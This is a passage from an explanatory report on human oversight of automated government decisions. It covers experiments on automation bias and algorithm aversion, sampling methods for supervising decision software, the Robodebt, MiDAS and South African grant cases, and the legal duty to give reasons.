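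| Date | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two experiments the differences were too small to be statistically significant, but the civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. They took part a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of an algorithm that used nationality as a risk factor. Civil servants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms treated the two sources about equally, which supports the view that the scandal had made the others wary.

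The experiment is good evidence that officials do not automatically defer to a score when contrary evidence is presented alongside it, but it does not show that they catch errors, because it had no right answer. Participants had also read that the score predicted performance with 95 per cent accuracy. If a real score were that accurate, many of the overrides would have been mistakes.

Later work also finds people rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups showed *algorithm aversion*, here meaning the rejection of correct advice, significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it does not show what either group would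 have overlooked when the system gave no alert.

The Dutch and American results may differ from those of the Los Angeles caseworkers because the tasks differed. The school board members had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, while the caseworkers had only their own uncertain knowledge of complicated rules. Experience may also matter. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected officials to defer more as they got used to systems that performed well, and many people have got used to such systems since 2021.

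The AI Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can also lead people to discount good output. Suppose an on-screen warning raises the share of errors caught from 40 to 60 per cent, but also raises wrongful overrides from 2 to 4 per cent. In the example of 10,000 outputs, reviewers would then correct 300 wrong decisions but wrongly override 380 correct ones, and a manager who counted only the extra corrections would miss this harm.

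Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings are effective, so the written cautions that *Loomis* requires in Wisconsin's sentencing reports may have little effect.

### Selective adherence and discrimination

Reviewers may also follow advice about some people more readily than the same advice about others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call it *selective adherence* when people accept advice because it fits a stereotype. In their second and third experiments, they gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname for half the participants and a typical Dutch surname for the rest.

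Among citizens in 2020, 12.3 per cent followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had the Dutch one. This evidence is fairly weak, because the gap was significant only on the more lenient one-sided test. Whether an algorithm or a consultant had produced the score made no significant difference. Among civil servants in 2021 the pattern reversed, with 5 per cent following the score for the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent for the Dutch one. The scandal is again the most likely reason, though officials answering a government-linked survey may also have wanted to appear fair.

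The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that varied whether the AI itself discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals were paid according to how well an applicant they chose had done.

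One group of 460 participants decided without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally often, but neither had much influence. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The models still affected gender bias: without AI, the professionals favoured women, but with the fair model they showed no such preference, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The fair model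 did not remove bias by nationality, and participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

An officer who looks at one pair of applicants at a time will struggle to stop this, because each choice of a man over a woman may be defensible and the discrimination appears only across hundreds of choices. Someone therefore has to examine the totals. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the experiment, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they lacked such feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

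The experiment also shows that the net-gain formula can mislead an office that counts only bad predictions as "wrong" outputs. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout, and the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91 per cent against 85). Such an office would therefore prefer the discriminatory generic model and count every refusal to follow it as a possible mistake. The office has to treat an output that rests on an unlawful ground as wrong, even if the prediction turns out to be correct.

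Swapping names is an easy way to look for this kind of bias. The Dutch experiments used this method to test people, and Worledge and colleagues used it to test their software assistant. They ran 155 debt cases through the assistant eight times each, with names that suggested different races and genders, and its accuracy hardly changed. A benefits office could plant the same error in two files that differ only in the name and compare how often officers catch it in each.

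### Judges and child-welfare screeners at work

Experiments can use cases with a known right answer, but they cannot fully reproduce the pressures of a real office. Field studies observe reviewers under those pressures, but the right answer may be impossible to know. For example, if a judge detains a defendant whom a risk score rated safe, nobody will learn whether he would have come back to court, so her override can't be classed as right or wrong.

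Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise a 2018 study in which Stevenson compared detention in Kentucky before and after a 2011 reform that made risk scores mandatory in pretrial hearings. Judges released more people at first, but within a few years the effect had almost disappeared. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black defendant. Similarly, laypeople in 2019 experiments gave more weight to a score if it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one.

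The Kentucky judges used their power to override, but used it unequally. A study that followed them for only the first six months would also have reported a success. An office could make the same mistake if it tests its reviewers only in the month after launch.

The best-known field evidence that people do catch errors comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the system display wrong scores for some calls, so researchers knew which scores were wrong, which they usually don't in field studies. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they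 could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records.

Much larger trials of language models are now under way in courts, but they measure outcomes other than whether reviewers catch errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. A district court with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and the rated quality of written judgments rose slightly.

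These results are encouraging for productivity, but they don't measure how often judges accepted a false statement of law from the assistant or rejected a true one. The appeal rate is a poor substitute, because parties appeal only if they suspect an error and can afford to pursue it. The logs of the judges' conversations with the assistant are more useful. Judges with the specific training used the assistant more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are more likely and checking takes longer. This training may protect people by keeping errors out of judges' work, whether or not it helps judges spot them.

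### Green's objection to oversight rules

A law that relies on human reviewers may cause harm if they often fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems because lawmakers assume people can provide it. An agency can answer criticism of its fraud model by pointing to the officer who checks each case, and the supplier can say that its product is only advisory. If a claimant is then wrongly refused, both can blame the officer, who may have had only three minutes to review the case.

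The second part of the argument holds even if some reviewers catch errors, as long as agencies adopt a system because of a safeguard that nobody has tested. Few of the laws discussed so far require such a test.

The first part now looks too sweeping. The Allegheny screeners responded to errors they had not been told about, the law students improved on a fairly accurate assistant for several requirements, and Queensland's reviewers remove most of the false accusations that its traffic cameras would otherwise produce. Each group could check the output against a file, a caller's account or a photograph. The Los Angeles caseworkers had no such material to check against, and they did badly.

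Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm in a particular decision at all before adopting it, and to show empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with its approval. A minister who hears that human review does not work may wrongly conclude that the office can keep the software and save the reviewers' salaries.

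Public approval of every system would be slow, and hard to justify for software that sorts incoming post. Requiring evidence is more practical. Before launch, an agency could publish the software's error rate, the share of planted errors its officers caught, and the share of correct outputs they wrongly changed, each with a margin of uncertainty. If the figures showed that the officers made the results worse overall, but the law required a person to decide, the agency could not remove them. It would have to improve the review or stop giving them the software's advice.

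## Supervising a system that decides by default

When software issues decisions by default, most files have no human reviewer whose work the office could test. A supervisor has to find errors in other ways and be able to act on them. Suppose a benefits office issues 100,000 automatic decisions a year, about 400 each working day, and makes one person responsible for supervising them.

### What the supervisor must be able to do

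| Power | What it takes in practice |
|---|---|
| See outcomes by group | Weekly counts of grants, refusals and debts, split by such things as age, district and type of income |
| Examine samples | Random files with the original evidence, not only the software's summary |
| Receive complaints and appeal results | A record of why each person objected and how the case ended |
| Hold a class of decisions | A way to keep, say, all refusals based on tax data in the office while other decisions go out |
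| Stop the system | Authority to halt it at once, and a plan for paying people in the meantime |
| Reopen past cases | A log of the data and the version of the rules behind every decision |

Staff who answer the telephone often hear about a fault before it appears in any statistics. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated the Australian debt scheme described below, recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems and for managers to respond. The supervisor should receive those reports directly and shouldn't answer to a manager whose targets depend on how much money the software saves.

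### Stopping a decision and repairing one

Suppose a faulty data feed makes one decision in 20 wrong, and the supervisor notices after ten working days. By then the software has made 4,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong. If the office sends each letter on the day of the decision, she can stop none of the 200. If it holds every decision for two days before sending it, the latest 800 are still unsent, and she can stop about 40 wrong ones. The other 160 or so have taken effect, and she can only repair them.

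If she had noticed by the end of the second day, she could have stopped every wrong decision made up to then. A waiting period is therefore of little use unless someone looks at the results before it ends.

Repair means finding everyone affected, correcting the decision and paying what the office owes. The office should do this without waiting for people to complain, which is why it needs the log.

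Switching the software off can also do harm. If it grants 360 of 400 claims a day, switching it off delays money for those 360 people to protect the other 40, some of whom it would have refused correctly. It is usually better to hold only refusals and demands for repayment and let the grants continue. The office should also decide in advance what triggers a hold, for example three wrong refusals in a weekly sample of 50. Otherwise the supervisor will have to argue for a hold while the backlog grows and her managers question whether three errors justify it.

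### Three hundred files without an error

Suppose the supervisor checks a random sample of 300 of the year's 100,000 decisions against the evidence and finds no error. The others may still include errors. If 1 per cent of all the decisions were wrong, each one she drew would have a 99 per cent chance of being right, and all 300 would be right with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At any higher error rate, that probability would be lower. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate.

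If a sample of *n* files contains no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. This comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A supervisor who reads 300 files at twelve minutes each spends 60 hours. If none contains an error, the limit is 1 per cent, so up to 1,000 of 100,000 people could still have a wrong decision.

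| Errors found in 300 files | 95% upper limit | Wrong decisions still possible in 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 1,600 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 2,600 |

To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, she would need to check 3,000 files without finding an error, which would take 600 hours. That may be worth doing once, before launch, but hardly every month.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she catches only half of them, the true limit after a clean sample is 2 per cent, so the office should test her with planted errors, as it would test an approving officer. She has to check each decision against the law and the facts. If she only checks whether the software applied its own rule correctly, she will miss any error in the rule itself, even if it affects all 300 decisions.

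### Why a small group needs its own sample

If the office refuses one claim in ten, the sample of 300 contains about 30 refusals. If she finds no errors in those 30, the upper limit on the error rate for refusals is still nearly 10 per cent, so almost 1,000 of the year's 10,000 refusals could be wrong. Since refusals usually do the most harm, she should sample them separately.

The problem is worse for smaller groups. Suppose 1,000 of the claimants work for foreign employers, and the software gets 300 of their decisions wrong because it misreads their payslips. The general sample will contain about three of these claimants and has a 41 per cent chance of including none of the 300 errors. Even if she finds three correct files from the group, they are compatible with an error rate of up to 63 per cent.

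Checking 20 files drawn from this group alone would take her four hours and would almost certainly expose the fault, since the chance that all 20 were right is below one in 1,000. Showing that a group has no serious problem takes much longer than detecting a large one, because she again needs about 300 files without an error to put a limit of 1 per cent on the error rate.

She can't do this for every group, so she uses the weekly totals and the complaints to choose which ones. When she later estimates the error rate for the whole office, she must weight each group by its true share of the cases, or the extra files will distort the result.

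### Why appeals undercount errors

Appeals reach the supervisor without extra work, and an independent body has already checked them. But they are not a random sample of decisions, since many people with a wrong decision never appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), a study of how Australian agencies use tribunal decisions, notes that some people lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to seek a review. The software may also be worst at handling those people's circumstances. People also rarely appeal against an overpayment before the office asks for the money back.

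Appeals are slow as well. The median tribunal case against Services Australia, the country's welfare agency, took 16 weeks in 2023–24. In that time, the imaginary office would issue 32,000 more decisions under the same rule.

The Ombudsman recommends that agencies report to senior managers every quarter on how often the tribunal overturns their decisions and how many cases end in settlement or withdrawal. Including settlements is sensible, because an agency that settles whenever it expects to lose would otherwise seem to make few mistakes. But a quarter is a long time when software decides by default, and the supervisor should see new appeals and their grounds every week.

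### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used the scheme now called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department demanded the money back unless she could show that she had reported correctly.

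For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 from July to December, lose her job, and then receive benefits for the next 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no wages. The software averages her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of hidden wages in each fortnight she was on benefits. The department already held data that contradicted this assumption of steady income, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026).

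Officials had warnings from the start. Legal advice in 2014 cautioned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, and by the end of 2016 critics were publicly questioning its accuracy and legality. Terry Carney, who wrote that article, was a tribunal member at the time and on 8 March 2017 gave the first of five rulings explaining why the method was unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal held that averaging was wrong for all or part of a debt. A further 114 decisions accepted it, but The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's finding that these had not considered the relevant law. Across both groups, the tribunal rejected the method in nearly four out of five decisions.

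The department neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor changed the method. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the department's appeals manager later said a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions a year for each member of the branch. Nobody had to read them all, because sorting the lost cases by the reason for losing would have shown a growing number lost over averaging. The Royal Commission found that neither of the two departments concerned had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions in this way.

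The department was able to stop the software, and it paused the scheme in January 2017. But it used the pause to deal with practical problems in the rollout and left the averaging in place. The Ombudsman, then investigating the scheme, concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior social services official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another official had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for ministers in 2015. Even an independent outside supervisor can therefore fail if she depends on the agency for information. The Royal Commission recommended giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and requiring officials by law to assist.

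The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected. Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people and puts the cost at A$2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. There were nearly 1,900 unfounded debts for each tribunal decision that rejected averaging.

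### Michigan's MiDAS

The unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' records with information from employers to find discrepancies. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how the claimants alleged the process worked. MiDAS spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings. When the result didn't match a claimant's own reports, the software sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had given false information on purpose. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud.

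The penalty could be four times the overpayment, on top of the repayment, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money.

Fraud findings and the agency's income from penalties both rose steeply after the launch. A supervisor could have read that as success, since a better detector would also find more fraud. She would have had to open some files to know which it was, and very few would have been enough. In 2017 the agency published the results of its own review of 62,784 fraud findings:

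| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Because 85 per cent of the automatic findings were wrong, anyone who checked the facts of three chosen at random would have had a 99.7 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

The second row gives reason to doubt that adding a person solves such problems, because even with staff involved, some 10,000 accusations of fraud were wrong. The table does not measure how much the staff helped, since the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. An employee whose instructions treat an unexplained discrepancy as fraud can follow them conscientiously and still accuse an honest claimant.

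The agency's managers could have stopped the automatic findings at any time, and they did so in August 2015, after nearly two years. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state settled the case for $20 million. The legislature has barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently that the person acted intentionally. This approval rule suits questions of intent because a mismatch between two records can show that a report was wrong but not that anyone lied.

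### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, for adults with almost no money. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. The social security agency, SASSA, takes applications only online and checks them automatically against bank accounts and government databases. Applicants qualify if they have less than R624 a month.

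The bank check counted every deposit as income, so if a woman's brother sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, she was over the limit for that month. The databases were out of date and listed people as employed or studying long after they had stopped. In the High Court judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) records that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

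The totals contained plenty of warning signs. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when stricter rules began. Part of the fall must have come from a lower income limit, which the government later raised. But the government estimated that 18.3 million people of the right age were below the limit, and in March 2023 only 14 million applied and 8.3 million succeeded. A supervisor needed that outside estimate to detect the people who never applied because they had no smartphone, since they did not appear in SASSA's own files. Researchers had suggested in 2021 that the checks were wrongly rejecting about 35 per cent of eligible claimants, and SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports.

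The appeal results were useless as a warning, for a different reason from Robodebt's. At a later hearing, counsel for the applicants said that people lodged a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That rate does not show that the original decisions were nearly all correct, because an overturn rate is informative only if the appeal body can see something the software did not. The regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, and the appeal repeated the same kind of checks. If the first check wrongly counted the brother's R700 as income, the second would normally do so too.

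SASSA itself could probably have stopped relying on the checks, since the regulations said that it "may" use them, and the minister could have changed the regulations. On 23 January 2025, Judge Twala declared the provisions on bank and database checks unconstitutional and invalid. He held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments. He also ordered the government to allow applications at SASSA's offices and new evidence on appeal. He found that the checks served to keep down the number of recipients and therefore the cost. The government denies this and says that the checks prevent fraud.

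The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for SASSA argued that with about 15 million people on the system, human processing would cause "administrative paralysis", as GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports. He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. He also warned, according to Roberts, that payments would stop if the court changed the verification method, because SASSA would have to redesign the programme.

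The argument about scale is a fair objection to having an official approve 15 million cases a month, but a weak defence of these particular checks, because software can also be programmed to ignore a single deposit or to request information about it before refusing. The warning about payments mainly shows what happens when an agency builds a system with no fallback. The agency could, for instance, have kept paying existing recipients while it held new refusals.

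The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). Anyone who cites the High Court's ruling should therefore check whether it has been overturned. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley concludes from the High Court's ruling that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that someone must monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

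### Faults that no single file reveals

None of these failures depended on advanced AI. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the Australian government had hoped to use AI for Robodebt but turned to fixed rules after its own data scientists warned that the data might not be good enough. In all three schemes, the software largely did what officials had designed it to do, and the main fault was in the rule.

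An approving officer could not have fixed the rule by checking cases one at a time. In a Robodebt file she would have found a genuine tax figure, correctly divided by 26, and in a South African file a real deposit of more than R624. If she had applied the rule she was given, she would have approved both. She could have protected the person concerned by demanding payslips or asking about the deposit, but she would then have been replacing the rule in her own cases, and it would still have applied to everyone whose file went to a colleague.

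Supervision can work better than approval when one cause produces many errors that each look reasonable alone. Suppose 500 of the office's 100,000 claimants live in one town, where a large employer changes its payroll software, and refusals there rise from 50 a year to 100. An officer who approves 35 files a day would see a claim from that town about once every six working days, and each refusal would be based on a plausible income. A supervisor who compares districts would see 100 refusals where she expected 50, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 65. She can hold the town's refusals that afternoon and ask the employer what changed.

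The supervisor can also test the system with invented cases instead of waiting for real ones. Testing Robodebt with a seasonal worker who earned wages for only six months of the year would have exposed its income averaging before the first letter went out.

Approval remains the better choice where errors are rare, unrelated and hard to undo. If 100 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong for 100 different reasons, they leave no pattern in the totals, and a random sample of 300 has only about a one in four chance of containing any of them, so a person has to read each file to find them.

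A supervisor who discovers that the rule is unlawful needs more than the power to stop the system, because her managers may restart it with the same rule, as Robodebt's did in 2017. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider establishing a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Carney argues that Australia's reforms have restored adequate routes for individual grievances but have neglected measures against harm to whole groups. The 424 rulings make his criticism convincing, because the tribunal repeatedly told the department that the method was wrong, but each ruling changed only one person's debt. Whoever supervises such a system should be able to take a suspected fault in the rule to an authority outside the agency, and the agency should have to hold the affected decisions until that authority answers.

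## Giving reasons for a decision made with AI

The duty to give reasons requires a public body to tell the person affected the factual and legal grounds of its decision. It exists partly so that people can spot mistakes. If every Robodebt letter had stated plainly how the department calculated the debt, anyone who had worked for only half the year could have seen the error.

Reasons help the person affected decide whether to object to a decision, and to which part of it. They also let a court review the decision, since a judge cannot tell whether an office applied the right income limit unless the office states which one it used. Having to give reasons also makes the official think, because an official who must name the payslip that proves an income has to open it first. Delsignore and Ramajoli (2021), in *The 'Weakening' of the Duty to Give Reasons in Italy*, add that reasons allow people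 to accept the administration's point of view.

When an official writes the reasons for a decision, doing so usually helps the claimant understand it, allows a court to review it, and makes the official think about the case. Software can produce a letter that serves the first two purposes even though no official has thought about the case.

### Where the duty comes from

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration, and Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to state their reasons. Both provisions bind the EU's own institutions, so a national benefits office's duty to give reasons comes mainly from national law. According to Pesch's (2025) summary of the EU standard in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, an authority must state the relevant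 facts, the legal rules and its decisive considerations concisely and understandably. It may give shorter reasons when a decision follows its consistent practice.

Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to give reasons for every written or electronic decision. It makes an exception for decisions issued in large numbers or by automatic means, if the individual case does not call for reasons. An authority would be unwise to use that exception for refusals. Dutch, Italian and Spanish statutes also require authorities to give reasons.

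English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for decisions. Gordon Anthony, who wrote the UK part of the comparative study by Zußner and Wang, explains that the common law obliges decision-makers to give reasons when fairness requires them, and that these must be "proper, adequate and intelligible". Many statutes also require reasons for particular decisions. American courts reach a similar result through their rule against arbitrary action, under which an agency must connect the facts it found with the choice it made.

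Some decisions need very little explanation. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light, where a simple description of the event is enough.

### Reasons, explanations and code

Suppose an office refuses a woman housing benefit and she asks why. It could give her three different things, which people often confuse.

| What she receives | Example | What she can do with it |
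|---|---|---|
| Reasons for this decision | "Your income in March was €1,940. The legal limit is €1,800." | Show that €600 of it was a back payment |
| An explanation of the system | "The software adds up all payments on the latest payslip and compares the total with the limit." | Notice that it treats every back payment as monthly income |
| Access to the code | The program and, for a trained model, its parameters | Have an expert test it |

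A trained model's code may contain millions of numbers without including a lawful ground for refusing anyone. An office can give complete reasons for a refusal while keeping its code secret, although claimants who suspect a hidden bias sometimes go to court to obtain it.

### The woman who could not get a phone contract

The EU's leading ruling on explaining a system is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she wanted to know how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even indicated that her credit was very good.

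An Austrian court ordered the company to explain how it had scored the woman, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, thought the company had already done enough. The next court appointed an expert, who recommended disclosing the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check the calculation.

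On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how a solely automated decision about them was made. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies it, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

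If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. Austria could not keep a provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal trade secrets.

The Court was right to prefer an explanation that people can use over one that only experts can follow. But telling people which different data would have changed the result can mislead by omission. Suppose a city lends tenants money for deposits, and its software gives an applicant 58 points when she needs 60. She would have reached 60 if she had saved €150 more, lived at her address two years longer, or been five years older. If the city mentions only the savings, its explanation is true but conceals possible age discrimination. The explanation should therefore include factors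 that she cannot change.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The ruling concerns decisions that are solely automated. A claimant has no such right under the GDPR if an officer read the file properly before following a faulty score.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*). The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It still applies when an official is involved in the decision. The duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027, so a claimant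 would probably struggle to rely on Article 86 before then.

The right covers an AI system that evaluates someone's housing benefit, but probably not one that selects tax returns for an audit. A taxpayer therefore depends on the older duty to give reasons.

### Criteria in France, assumptions in the Netherlands

French law is more specific. De Bellis reports that an authority must, on request, tell someone how far it relied on an algorithm, which criteria the program used and how it weighted them. Suppose a town allocates nursery places by giving 10 points if both parents work, 6 for a sibling already at the nursery and 4 for living nearby. The last place went to a child with 16 points, and a father learns that his daughter received 14, 10 because both parents work and 4 for living nearby. He can see that the town failed to count her brother, who already attends the nursery, and that she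 should have received 20.

This works well for a points system, but a short list of weights cannot describe a model in which thousands of factors interact. France also makes exceptions, including one for the prevention of offences that covers the source code of software used to detect tax fraud.

Dutch courts require an authority to disclose fully and promptly the assumptions and data behind an automated decision, so that the decision is not a black box to the person affected. The authority need not release its whole data set if it explains its choices about the input. This duty would have been the most useful one in Robodebt, because the authority could have listed its criteria and weights, including annual income, without disclosing its false assumption that earnings were steady.

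### Mrs Lupin's tax bill

Zußner and Wang study how 11 jurisdictions would handle a hypothetical case. Mrs Lupin receives a demand for more tax for 2022 and a penalty for alleged fraud. An algorithm called the Income Variations Targeting System flagged her, and the tax authority can give no other reason. Yet her income and the tax she paid were the same in 2021 as in 2022.

| Jurisdiction | Main objection to the demand | Likely result |
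|---|---|---|
| Italy, Spain | No reasons | The court can annul the demand |
| Netherlands | No reasons | The court annuls it or lets the authority repair its reasoning |
| United Kingdom | Fairness required reasons | The court quashes it and the authority decides again |
| EU, in a field where it can impose penalties | No human intervention or, if there was some, no reasons | The court annuls it and the authority decides again |
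| Germany | No proof | The court sets the correct tax, and the fraud charge fails |
| France | The authority has not justified its correction | The court cancels or reduces the tax |
| Austria | The decision is wrong, if her account is correct | The court establishes the facts and decides itself |
| Estonia | The authority has not ensured that the decision is accurate | The authority must review it |
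| China | No reasons or no evidence | A higher authority or a court quashes it |
| United States, federal tax | Arbitrary without an explanation | A human appeals officer explains or cancels it |

None of the contributors thinks that "the algorithm" is a sufficient answer. But the objection affects what Mrs Lupin wins. If a court annuls the demand for lack of reasons, the authority may issue the same demand again with better ones. If the court examines the evidence and sets the tax itself, as in Germany, the dispute is over. German law would not let her sue for an explanation without also challenging the tax.

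The case is also easier than most real ones, because the authority admits that it cannot explain its decision. In Italy, according to the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, AI risk analysis selects taxpayers with inconsistencies for closer examination. An inspector who follows up a lead may then find an actual ground for the demand. Mrs Lupin's unchanged income also proves less than it seems to, since she could have declared the same salary in both years and hidden something else in the second.

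De Bellis observes that authorities normally used to give reasons with a decision, but increasingly explain automated decisions during an internal review. A review is suited to correcting reasons, not to giving them for the first time, because someone who does not know why she owes €2,400 cannot judge whether it is worth asking for a review.

### Two letters to Mrs Lupin

An inadequate statement of reasons might read:

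> Our Income Variations Targeting System has identified an irregularity in your 2022 tax return after analysing numerous parameters and historical data. You owe €2,400 in additional tax and a penalty of €240.

Mrs Lupin cannot answer this letter because it contains no fact about her that she could dispute. Adding her score of 87 and the threshold of 80, or enclosing the code, would not help.

Suppose an officer then investigates and finds that she let a flat. An adequate statement might read:

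> We have increased your income tax for 2022 by €2,400 and imposed a penalty of €240.
>
> You declared a salary of €42,000, the same as in 2021. From January 2022 you also received rent for your flat in Mill Street, €9,600 in total (tenancy agreement, clause 3; bank statements, January to December). Rent is taxable under section 21 of the Income Tax Act. We deducted €1,600 for the repairs you documented and taxed the remaining €8,000 at your rate of 30 per cent.
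>
> In your letter of 4 May you explained that the tenant is your brother and that he was repaying a loan. We do not accept this. He paid exactly the monthly rent of €800 in the agreement, and you sent us no record of a loan.
>
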